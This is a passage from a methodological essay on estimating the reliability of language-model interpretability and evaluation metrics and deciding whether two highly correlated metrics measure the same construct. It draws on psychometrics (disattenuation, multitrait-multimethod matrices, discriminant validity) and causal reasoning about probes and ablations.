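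Westfall and Yarkoni discuss a related mistake, in which researchers argue that a new measure is better than an old one because only the new one is significant when both are in the regression. As an example, they cite a study of depressive symptoms that compared two shame questionnaires. In their calculations, the error rate of this argument typically peaks between 50% and 65%. The argument would be unsound even if both measures were perfectly reliable, because one weight can be significant and the other non-significant without the two differing significantly from each other.

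The correct test compares the two estimated weights directly. In the example with 200 prompts, they differ by 0.21 with a standard error of 0.33, so there is no real evidence that A has the larger weight. Random error in Y reduces both weights by the same factor, so it does not change their relative size.

### Estimating a metric's reliability

To estimate reliability, a team scores the same items several times while changing something that should not matter. Suppose it has K scores for each item. MSW is the average variance among an item's own scores, and MSB is K times the variance of the items' averages. The intraclass correlation then has two versions:

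reliability of a single score = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

reliability of the average of K scores = 1 − MSW / MSB

For example, if a probe scores each prompt twice, with an MSW of 0.01 and an MSB of 0.19, the reliability is 0.90 for a single score and 0.95 for the average of two. The correction has to use the single-score reliability if the correlation uses single scores, and the average-score reliability if it uses averages. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which tests language models as raters, likewise advises readers to interpret the two reliabilities separately.

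If a metric is an average over many prompts, the team can split the prompts in half and correlate the two half-scores. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) uses a similar split to correct regression slopes, on the assumption that both halves are equally noisy. The correlation between halves is the reliability of half the prompts, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full set by setting K to 2:

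reliability of K measurements = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single measurement.

Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to vary, which a team can apply before seeing any results. A setting is noise to average over if its values are interchangeable and a report of the result would not name it. If the report would name the setting, each value defines a separate measurement.

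By this rule, the wording of an instruction counts as noise, but the number of solved examples in a prompt does not, because papers name that number when they report results such as "two-shot accuracy". On a set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 percentage points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no solved examples and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging those results would have hidden the reversal. For a probe, the random seed would usually count as noise, but the layer the probe reads from would not.

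Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the metrics in SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. One probing metric was so stable that a difference of 0.008 between two single runs would be meaningful. Another metric tests whether disabling the features tied to one concept damages only the probe for that concept. At one setting, where its average score was 0.094, two runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

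A metric's reliability depends on how much the autoencoders differ, as well as on how stable its scores are on each one. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for very different autoencoders but 0.08 for these similar ones. Unreliability alone could produce much of that drop, so a low correlation between two metrics among similar items is weak evidence that they measure different things.

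Li and Ni gave 15 language models the same questions under several wordings and orders of the answer options to measure how difficult each question was for each model. The reliability of these difficulty measurements was at most 0.65 for every model with a single combination of wording and order.

When people or language models assign the scores, the right statistic for measuring their agreement depends on the study design. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends an intraclass correlation for two fixed judges who give continuous scores, Cohen's kappa for two fixed judges who sort items into categories, and Krippendorff's alpha when ratings are missing or the number of judges varies. The intraclass correlation is the most convenient for Spearman's formula because it is already a share of variance. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported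 no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since the judges may all have seen the same distorted material.

Some interpretability methods search for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. They score each connection, average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections with the highest average scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that averaging over a finite dataset and applying a cut-off turn small fluctuations in the scores into different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) builds on evidence that one popular method finds different circuits in resampled data, and proposes a variant that is at least as stable. If a metric depends on a cut-off, a team should estimate its reliability after applying the cut-off,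 because the correlation uses the resulting scores.

### The reliability of automated-interpretability scores

The most detailed figures for an interpretability metric come from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which examines scores for the descriptions that a language model writes after reading passages that activate a feature. It covers four kinds of score:

- Simulation is the correlation between the feature's activity and what a language model predicts from the description.
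- Detection measures how well a language model can use the description to tell passages that activate the feature from those that do not.
- Fuzzing is similar, but the model judges whether the right words in a passage are marked.
- Purity measures how exclusively the feature's strongest activity occurs with the described concept.

The researchers varied the text corpus (four), the random draw of passages (five), the model that wrote the description (two) and the description's wording (the original and three paraphrases). The next table gives the reliability of a single score, first for the small model Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

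| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The choice of reliability test can change the conclusion. For the detection score on Apertus-8B, rewording the descriptions gives a reliability of 0.93, which allows correlations of up to 0.96 with another metric. Drawing new passages gives a reliability of 0.07 and a maximum correlation of 0.27. If two such scores from the same draw correlated at 0.94, the correlation would therefore be mostly shared noise, unless something else about the second score explained it.

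The reliability figures for random draws are somewhat too low for this purpose, because their formula counts a shift that affects every feature equally as error, and such a shift cannot lower a correlation across features. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing these shifts would raise the reliability from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still very low.

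Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But simulation scores also differed between two corpora of general web text, and the ten highest-scoring features on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict.

The researchers also estimated how much each choice, including the autoencoder's architecture, contributes to the variance in scores. People often use these scores to compare architectures.

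| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia-160M, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus-8B, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus-8B, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
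| Apertus-8B, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus-8B, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Architecture accounts for at most 3% of the variance in all but one row, so when two papers report different scores for different autoencoders, the gap may come mainly from their corpora and draws. These percentages are not reliabilities. Reliability depends on differences between features, and the percentages add up to about 100% without any share for those differences.

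Comparing descriptions is a poor substitute for comparing their scores. For one feature, five draws produced almost identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The study used one language model for all scoring, so its figures leave out variation between scorers. An intraclass correlation below 0.50 is the study's suggested warning sign, but a claim based on a correlation of 0.94 needs a much higher standard.

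### Averaging repeated measurements

The simplest remedy is to measure each item more times and average the scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a metric with a reliability of 0.90 needs four measurements to reach 0.97, and one with a reliability of 0.50 needs 33. The detection score on Pythia-160M would need about 150 random draws.

Averaging assumes that errors are independent across measurements, and it reduces only the error from the steps that the team repeats. If the same judge rates the same passages ten times, averaging the ratings does not reduce the error from an unlucky choice of passages.

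Averaging repeated runs also tests whether A and B measure the same thing, without relying on Spearman's formula. If they do, and each has a reliability of 0.94, averaging four separate runs of each should raise their correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If each has a reliability of 0.97 and their constructs correlate at 0.97, the correlation should rise from 0.94 to only 0.96, and further averaging will never take it above 0.97. The runs for A have to be separate from the runs for B, or shared errors will distort the comparison.

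### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model estimates the unobserved constructs and the regression together. The team needs at least two measurements of each metric, such as A and B on two seeds each. The model treats the two A scores as noisy readings of one construct and the two B scores as noisy readings of another, and it predicts Y from the constructs. It must also allow the constructs to correlate, because a model that assumes they are unrelated can leave the false effect in place even if it includes measurement error.

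With only two metrics, a team can do a simple version of this correction by hand, by correcting each correlation for unreliability and putting the results into the usual regression formulas. In the example where only B's construct affects refusals, this raises the correlation between A and B to 0.98 and the correlation between B and Y to 0.60. The regression weights become 0 for A and 0.60 for B, as they should be.

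Westfall and Yarkoni compared ordinary regression with latent-variable models on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. Both versions often appeared to contribute separately to predicting behaviour in the ordinary regressions, but almost never in the latent-variable models.

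Correcting for measurement error makes the estimates less precise. Westfall and Yarkoni found that detecting a partial correlation of 0.20 with 80% power took about 200 people when the control variable was measured perfectly, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when its reliability was 0.4. The constructs in those simulations correlated at only 0.70. The variance inflation factor is 8.6 for metrics that correlate at 0.94 and 25 for constructs that correlate at 0.98, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. If the constructs correlate perfectly, the model cannot estimate their separate effects.

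These models also assume that errors in different measurements are independent unless the team specifies otherwise. If A and B come from the same runs, the team should add a correlation between their errors for each run.

### Trying a range of reliabilities

If a team has only one score per item and cannot repeat the measurement, for example because the model is no longer available, it can still check whether its conclusion holds across a range of plausible reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni do this by fixing each metric's error variance at (1 − assumed reliability) × the metric's variance and refitting the statistical model for each assumed value.

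In one example, two measures of agreeableness both predict illegal drug use only if their reliabilities are at least 0.92. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the apparent evidence for two separate effects disappears. For extraversion, no assumed reliability made both measures significant.

The next table does the same for the refusal example, where B's true reliability is 0.92 and A has no error.

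| Assumed reliability of B | Corrected correlation of A and B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.72 | 1.32 |

At an assumed reliability of 1.00, A seems to explain away much of B, but at 0.92, B explains A away completely. At 0.90, A has a large negative weight that looks like suppression but comes entirely from overcorrection. Below about 0.88, the corrected correlation exceeds 1 and there is no valid solution.

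Estimating B's reliability precisely enough to choose between these rows takes a lot of data. Measuring 200 prompts twice would give a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 0.94, which covers the last three rows. Narrowing the interval to ±0.005 would take about 3,600 prompts. If the verdict changes within the plausible range of reliabilities, the team should report the whole range of weights and not claim that either metric explains the other away.

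## Deciding whether the two metrics measure the same thing

Correcting for measurement error gives a better estimate of how closely two constructs are related, but a high corrected correlation doesn't prove that they are the same construct. Psychologists often face this problem because new questionnaires tend to correlate highly with old ones.

The jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures with different names measure different things, and the jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives examples from personality research. Grit and conscientiousness have different names but may be largely the same trait. The label "orderliness" covers both the statements "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", although the first may have more to do with spontaneity.

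Someone who makes the construct claim about A and B is alleging a jangle fallacy, in which one property is treated as two because it has two names. If the claim is wrong, a team that drops B and lets A stand for both properties commits the jingle fallacy, which treats two properties as one. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have paid less attention to the jingle fallacy, partly because standard statistics can detect redundancy fairly easily.

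### How high a correlation is too high

*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) defines two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. The definition applies to measures, not to constructs, so two probes can lack discriminant validity even if the model properties they target are distinct. Better probes might separate those properties.

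The definition sets no cut-off, and researchers disagree about where to put one. Some methodologists recommend 0.85 and others 0.90, often on the strength of simulations. Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations cannot settle the matter, because the best cut-off depends largely on how someone designs the simulation, so each field has to agree on its own. In the organizational research they reviewed, people generally saw a problem above 0.90 and none below 0.80, and disagreed in between. They therefore propose four classes, based on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation:

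| Upper end of the interval | Class | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | No problem | Report that there is no evidence of a problem |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Marginal | Discuss the cause; treating the measures as distinct is probably safe |
| 0.90 to 1 | Moderate | Check earlier studies of the same measures before interpreting results |
| 1 or above | Severe | Rethink the definitions, the measures or both |

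If the errors are independent, a raw correlation of 0.94 always falls in one of the last two classes, because the correction can only raise it. The sample size may determine whether the problem is moderate or severe. Suppose A and B each have a reliability of 0.97, so the corrected correlation is 0.97. If a team estimates the correlation and both reliabilities from separate sets of 100 prompts, the interval runs from 0.944 to 0.994 and the problem is moderate. With 50 prompts in each set, the upper end is just above 1 and the problem is severe.

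A small sample can therefore be enough to produce a high upper end. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, the upper end reached 0.90 in 53% of samples of 100 and 7% of samples of 1,000. Their classes suit researchers who want to show that two measures differ, but a team that wants to show that A and B are the same should look at the lower end. In the example with 100 prompts, the data are compatible with a corrected correlation as low as 0.944, which would leave 11% of the variance in B's construct unrelated to A's.

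Researchers also disagree about which statistic to use. A popular criterion from Fornell and Larcker treats two questionnaires as distinct if their constructs share less variance than each construct shares, on average, with its own questions. Rönkkö and Cho show that this criterion can fail the more distinct of two pairs and pass the less distinct one. Two constructs that correlate at 0.75 share 56% of their variance, so they fail if each explains 52% of the variance in its questions, but two that correlate at 0.91 share 83% and pass if each explains 85%.

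A newer criterion, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, is an old version of the disattenuated correlation under a new name. It assumes that all the questions are equally good. *HTMT2 an improved criterion for assessing discriminant validity* describes a revision that is less biased when they are not, but the revision works only if all the questions correlate positively.

Another common method is to compare a one-factor statistical model with a two-factor model. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* does this for two groups of tests that are both called "attention control". The two-factor model fitted significantly better both times people took the tests, so the groups do not measure exactly the same thing. But a significant result does not show how much they differ, because even a trivial difference would be significant in a large enough sample.

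No correlation cut-off works in every case. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet one is biological and the other psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. Conversely, a thermometer that registers only temperatures above freezing and one that registers only those below have readings that correlate at about 0.45, even though both measure temperature.

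### Measuring several properties in several ways

A corrected correlation can also be high because both metrics use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. To separate them, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one matrix. Campbell and Fiske then look for four things:

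1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used.

The first is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about a trait. The other three are evidence of discriminant validity.

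One of their examples closely resembles the problem of A and B. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. The reliabilities were 0.83 and 0.92, so the corrected correlation is about 1.00, which on its own would suggest that hunger and thirst are a single drive. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, or 0.69 after correction. Campbell and Fiske attribute the high correlation to the apparatus. Presumably some animals run more than others whether they are hungry or thirsty. Correcting for random error doesn't remove the effect of that stable difference.

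Their classic case of a test that failed is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. They took three of its subtests and matched each with a subtest of ordinary mental alertness that used a similar method: memory, comprehension or vocabulary. Averaging the correlations in their table gives:

| Pair of subtests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both social intelligence, different methods | 0.28 |
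| Both mental alertness, different methods | 0.48 |
| One of each, different methods | 0.33 |
| One of each, same method | 0.42 |

The subtests of social intelligence correlated less with one another than with subtests of mental alertness, even when the methods differed. The test therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability. These correlations are all far below 0.94, so comparing them can reveal a problem that no cut-off would detect.

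For an interpretability example, suppose that A is a probe for harmful content and B a probe for deceptive intent, and that people also rate each prompt on both properties. The correlations might be:

| | Harm probe (A) | Deception probe (B) | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe (B) | 0.94 | | |
| Harm rating | 0.70 | 0.69 | |
| Deception rating | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The people rating the prompts clearly distinguish harm from deception, since their two ratings correlate at only 0.45. The probes do not separate the two properties, and the harm probe even predicts the deception ratings slightly better than the deception probe does. Both probes probably respond to the same mixture of harm and deception. This justifies calling B redundant, but it doesn't show that the model represents harm and deception as one thing, because a better deception probe might separate them.

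The second method has to be quite different from the first. Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree, and two linear probes trained on the same activations would have very little. So would two scores that share steps, such as using the same program to extract answers.

The original procedure does not correct correlations for measurement error and has no significance tests. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) address both weaknesses in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They use several questions per score to estimate corrected correlations, then test each criterion formally. Their data cover 18,047 students and five attributes, such as interest and achievement, each measured in five school subjects. The school subjects take the place of methods, although the differences between them are also interesting in themselves. An interpretability team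 could treat a model's layers the same way.

### Comparing how the two metrics relate to everything else

If two metrics measure the same thing, they should also have similar relationships with other variables. This test fits what philosophers of psychology call the nomological account of measurement, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this account for research on language models. One practical advantage is that researchers can easily run the same model on many more tasks, whereas testing the same people on many constructs is hard.

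A correlation of 0.94 guarantees much less similarity than most people would expect. The partial correlation of B and Y, controlling for A, has to lie between −1 and 1. Putting those two limits into its formula and solving for B's correlation with Y gives:

lowest r_BY = r_AB × r_AY − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AY²))

highest r_BY = r_AB × r_AY + √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AY²))

If A is uncorrelated with Y, the first term is zero and the square root is √0.1164, so B's correlation with Y can be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.34. If A correlates with Y at 0.30, the first term is 0.282 and the square root is 0.325, so B's correlation with Y can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.61, which means B could be unrelated to Y or correlate with it twice as strongly as A does.

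The construct claim allows far less variation. Suppose that A and B measure one construct and that their errors are independent of each other and of Y. Each metric's correlation with Y is then the construct's correlation multiplied by the square root of that metric's reliability, so

r_BY / r_AY = √(reliability of B / reliability of A)

This ratio must be the same for every outcome. The two reliabilities multiply to 0.94² and neither can exceed 1, so the ratio must also lie between 0.94 and 1/0.94 (about 1.06). The table compares the two ranges.

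| A's correlation with Y | Possible range for B | Range if A and B measure one construct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 to 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 to 0.61 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 to 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.96 |

A single outcome outside the last column is therefore evidence against the construct claim, if the gap is larger than sampling error. The high correlation between A and B makes small gaps easier to detect, because most sampling error affects both metrics' correlations with Y in the same way. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between those two correlations is only about 0.03, and a team has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. The difference can never exceed √(2 × (1 − 0.94)), or about 0.35.

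A team that tries 20 outcomes should expect about one significant difference by chance, so it should choose the outcomes beforehand. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends stating in advance which outcomes should correlate equally with both measures and which should not. For the harm and deception probes, useful outcomes would be those for which harm and deception should differ, such as whether a prompt contains a false statement or mentions a weapon. Outcomes that any probe of bad behaviour would predict are much less informative.

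Some researchers list each metric's correlations with outside outcomes, then correlate the two lists to get a single measure of similarity. That single figure can hide real differences. Suppose A correlates with five outcomes at −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and B at −0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The two lists correlate at 0.98, but four of the five pairs differ by 0.1, which is more than the construct claim allows.

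Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that comparing correlations gives no principled threshold for failure, and turns a similar comparison into a hypothesis test. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict better than an outcome it should not predict, after calibrating its predictions to each outcome. In admissions data, an algorithm passed when the outcome it should not predict was gender, but not when it was race. A team could use the test to check whether a harm probe predicts harmfulness better than it predicts whether a prompt is long. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference.

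Even a clear difference in outside correlates can be interpreted in two ways. If B also responds to length, it may measure a different construct from A, or the same construct with a bias. Campbell and Fiske observed that one researcher's unwanted response style may be the trait that another wants to measure. The choice depends on what B is for, so the team cannot settle it with statistics.

### Three disputes in psychology

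Psychologists have argued for decades about whether pairs of measures with corrected correlations below 0.94 capture the same thing. Three of these disputes show how much the answer depends on the method.

In *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) compared reasoning with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In four studies of more than 400 people each, the corrected correlations between the two abilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The two could still be told apart because reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, and working memory to processing speed.

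*Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined 86 samples and found a corrected correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. In a reply the same year, Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated the correlation at about 0.85. In another, Kane, Hambrick and Conway reanalysed 14 datasets with more than 3,100 people and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning.

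Much of the disagreement came from the level of analysis. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests. Each test also measures skills specific to its own task, and an ordinary correction for unreliability doesn't remove them. The replies used factors estimated from several tests at once, which removes most of those skills. The estimates also covered different abilities, since general intelligence is broader than reasoning.

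The replies did not argue that the two abilities are identical. Kane and colleagues explicitly agreed that they are not, and Oberauer and colleagues treated working memory as a possible explanation of reasoning. That question is mostly settled, and the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben describes lists reasoning and working memory as separate but related. It remained unclear how closely they are related and whether one causes the other, because more correlations of the same kind could not answer the causal question.

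Researchers have had a narrower disagreement about whether job satisfaction is distinct from organizational commitment, meaning attachment to one's employer. Rönkkö and Cho report that Mathieu and Farr found a correlation of 0.78 in 1991 and saw no problem with treating the two as distinct, while Le and colleagues found 0.91 in 2010 and concluded that there was a problem. Le and colleagues also found that both attitudes related similarly to people's general tendencies towards good and bad moods.

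Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as error. Le and others had argued a year earlier that surveys given on a single occasion miss errors that last for that occasion, such as the effect of a passing mood. The two attitudes relate similarly to mood, which supports the view that they are redundant, but mood is only a small part of what each might predict. The concepts are also easy to tell apart, since someone can enjoy a job without feeling loyal to the company. A decisive study would need many people in that position. Rönkkö and Cho make the same point with an invented sample of blonde men and dark-haired women, where nobody could separate the effects of hair colour and gender.

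Grit is perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado About Grit*, combined 88 samples and found that grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.66, or 0.84 after correction. They questioned whether grit is a separate construct. Rönkkö and Cho contrast this with an earlier study that accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct despite a nearly identical corrected correlation of 0.83.

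The two halves of the grit questionnaire gave different results. Perseverance predicted academic performance even after Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness, which suggests that it measures something beyond conscientiousness. But this is weak evidence, because two noisy measures of the same trait can produce the same result. Jachimowicz and colleagues replied in 2018 that the questionnaire captures perseverance but not passion, and that adding a measure of passion helps predict performance. If they are right, the existing questionnaire may be largely redundant even though grit, as originally defined, is not. The dispute remained unresolved partly because the two sides had begun discussing different measures.

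### How far researchers have tested language-model metrics

When the items are whole language models, the first outside correlate to check is model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that when the usual factor models are applied to benchmark scores, they often extract a general "capability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. This model fits better than the usual factor models and removes the dominant factor.

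Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, provide a rare example of a full multitrait-multimethod analysis. They instructed language models to act as particular people and measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and creative imagination, in three ways:

- The simulated person rated itself on a questionnaire.
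- It chose between fixed options in 30 scenarios.
- It wrote free answers, which another language model scored.

In 360 tests on simulations of 75 well-known people and fictional characters, scores for the same trait from different methods had an average correlation of 0.73, and 99% of these correlations were significantly above zero. The correlation exceeded those between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of the tests. For people simulated from the chat logs in two other datasets, the figures were 75% and 63%.

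Results varied widely between traits, which the averages don't show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. Among the 75 well-known people and characters, creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Intellectual curiosity also did poorly in the other two datasets. The two traits belong to the same broad personality domain, so some confusion between them is unsurprising. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.94 between their scores would have little reason to treat them as separate.

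The results are encouraging for some traits, but the methods are less independent than they look. The same model produced all three sets of responses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias common to all three. A model might associate volatility with a certain way of talking and reproduce it in every format. The 360 tests also reuse the same 75 personas with four models and five kinds of description, so they amount to far fewer than 360 independent tests.

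Most researchers who build new text metrics do not go this far. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts such as bias. Many such measures rely on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, and treat the distance between two texts as the concept itself. They rated the evidence in each paper:

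| Kind of evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |

None of the papers fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic, style or length. Two papers could therefore both report measuring "bias" but measure different things. Li and colleagues call this a jangle fallacy, but using one name for two different things is usually called a jingle fallacy. Their ratings cover only what the papers reported. They recommend that future audits use independent raters and report how well the raters agree.

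They also tried part of their protocol on a score that detects gratitude in short texts. Features of topic and style explained 78% of the variance in the score. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because the topic features came from the words in each text, and words such as "thanks" are good evidence of gratitude. Adding the score to those features also improved detection of texts that people had labelled as grateful. The area under the curve, the probability of ranking a random grateful text above a random ungrateful one, rose from 0.966 to 0.983. The 78% would count against the score's discriminant validity only to the extent that it came from features unrelated to gratitude.

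## Separating the two metrics by intervention

Evidence that A and B measure different properties doesn't show which of those properties produces Y. To test which one does, a team has to change one property while holding the other fixed.

### Three structures with the same correlations

Take the earlier case in which A correlates with B at 0.94 and with refusals at 0.60, while B's correlation with refusals is 0.564 and its partial correlation is zero. (Measurement error in A would leave B a small weight.) At least three causal structures fit these numbers exactly:

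- Common cause: A's property causes both B's property and refusals. For example, a component that detects harm might trigger refusals and also make the model's tone more formal, which B measures.
- Chain: B's property causes A's property, which causes refusals. An early layer might detect harmful content (B), and a later layer might turn that into a signal to refuse (A).
- Noisy copy: B measures the same property as A, with added noise, and that property causes refusals.

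In the chain, B's property causes refusals, so A does not explain it away. B's weight is zero only because all of that property's influence passes through A's property. If the model refused too many harmless requests, the early detector might be the best place to fix the problem.

The structures make different predictions about interventions:

| Structure | Change A's property | Change B's property | Change B's property, hold A's fixed |
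|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | B and refusals change | Refusals stay the same | Refusals stay the same |
| Chain | Refusals change, B does not | A and refusals change | Refusals stay the same |
| Noisy copy | B and refusals change | A and refusals change | Impossible |

Holding A fixed is the closest equivalent to controlling for A in a regression, and it gives the same result whether the structure is a common cause or a chain. To distinguish the two, a team also needs to change B's property and let A respond.

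Sometimes we know in advance which way causation could run between A and B. Wysocki (2023), in *Aligning Methodology with Research Questions*, points out that causes precede effects, but that psychologists often have data from only one moment. Interpretability researchers can know the order because, in a single pass through a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the activations at one layer depend only on the input and earlier layers. If B comes from layer 10 and A from layer 20, A's property cannot have caused B's in that pass. The chain is still possible, and an earlier property could also drive both.

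### Why a regression cannot choose between them

Mediation means that a third variable carries the effect of one variable to another, as A does in the chain. Confounding means that a third variable causes both, as A does in the common cause. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, observe that researchers measure mediation, confounding and suppression in the same way, by how much a predictor's weight changes when they add the third variable. For standardised metrics, the change is:

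weight of B alone − weight of B alongside A = r_AB × weight of A

Both sides equal 0.564 here. In the chain, this is B's effect through A. In the common-cause case, B's true effect is zero, and 0.564 is the amount by which its simple correlation overstates that effect. In the earlier suppression example, where B's weight went from 0.40 to −1.41, the same formula gives 1.81.

MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and differ only conceptually. They also propose confidence intervals for confounding and suppression, adapted from methods for mediation. A team could use such an interval to judge how precisely it had estimated the 0.564, but not to decide whether to call it mediation or confounding, even if its software labels the number an "indirect effect".

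Controlling for A can therefore make an estimate better or worse. With a common cause, it corrects B's estimated effect from 0.564 to zero, but with a chain, it replaces a correct estimate of B's total effect with zero. Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, warn that an inappropriate control variable can leave an estimate more biased than no control, and that researchers rarely justify their choice in print. They argue that researchers must propose and defend a causal structure that includes the predictors, the outcome and plausible confounders. Researchers need the same justification when they test a probe while controlling for a model's confidence in its output, since confidence may be a step between what the probe measures and the outcome.

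*Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* advises against controlling for a mediator or a collider when estimating a causal effect. A collider is a variable that both the predictor and the outcome affect. A metric can become a collider if a team computes it too late. Suppose B's property has nothing to do with refusals, but the team reads A from activations after the model has begun its reply, so that both B's property and the refusal affect A. If A correlates with B at 0.94 and with refusals at 0.30, B's partial correlation with refusals, controlling for A, is −0.87, and the regression would show strong suppression even though B has no effect.

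### Ablating one set of components and sparing the other

When two metrics pick out different components, researchers can disable one set and leave the other intact. Yin and Steinhardt did this with induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. Each group still ranked high on the other's score, so the scores were related. Yin and Steinhardt did not rely on the correlation across all heads, because many heads score low on both.

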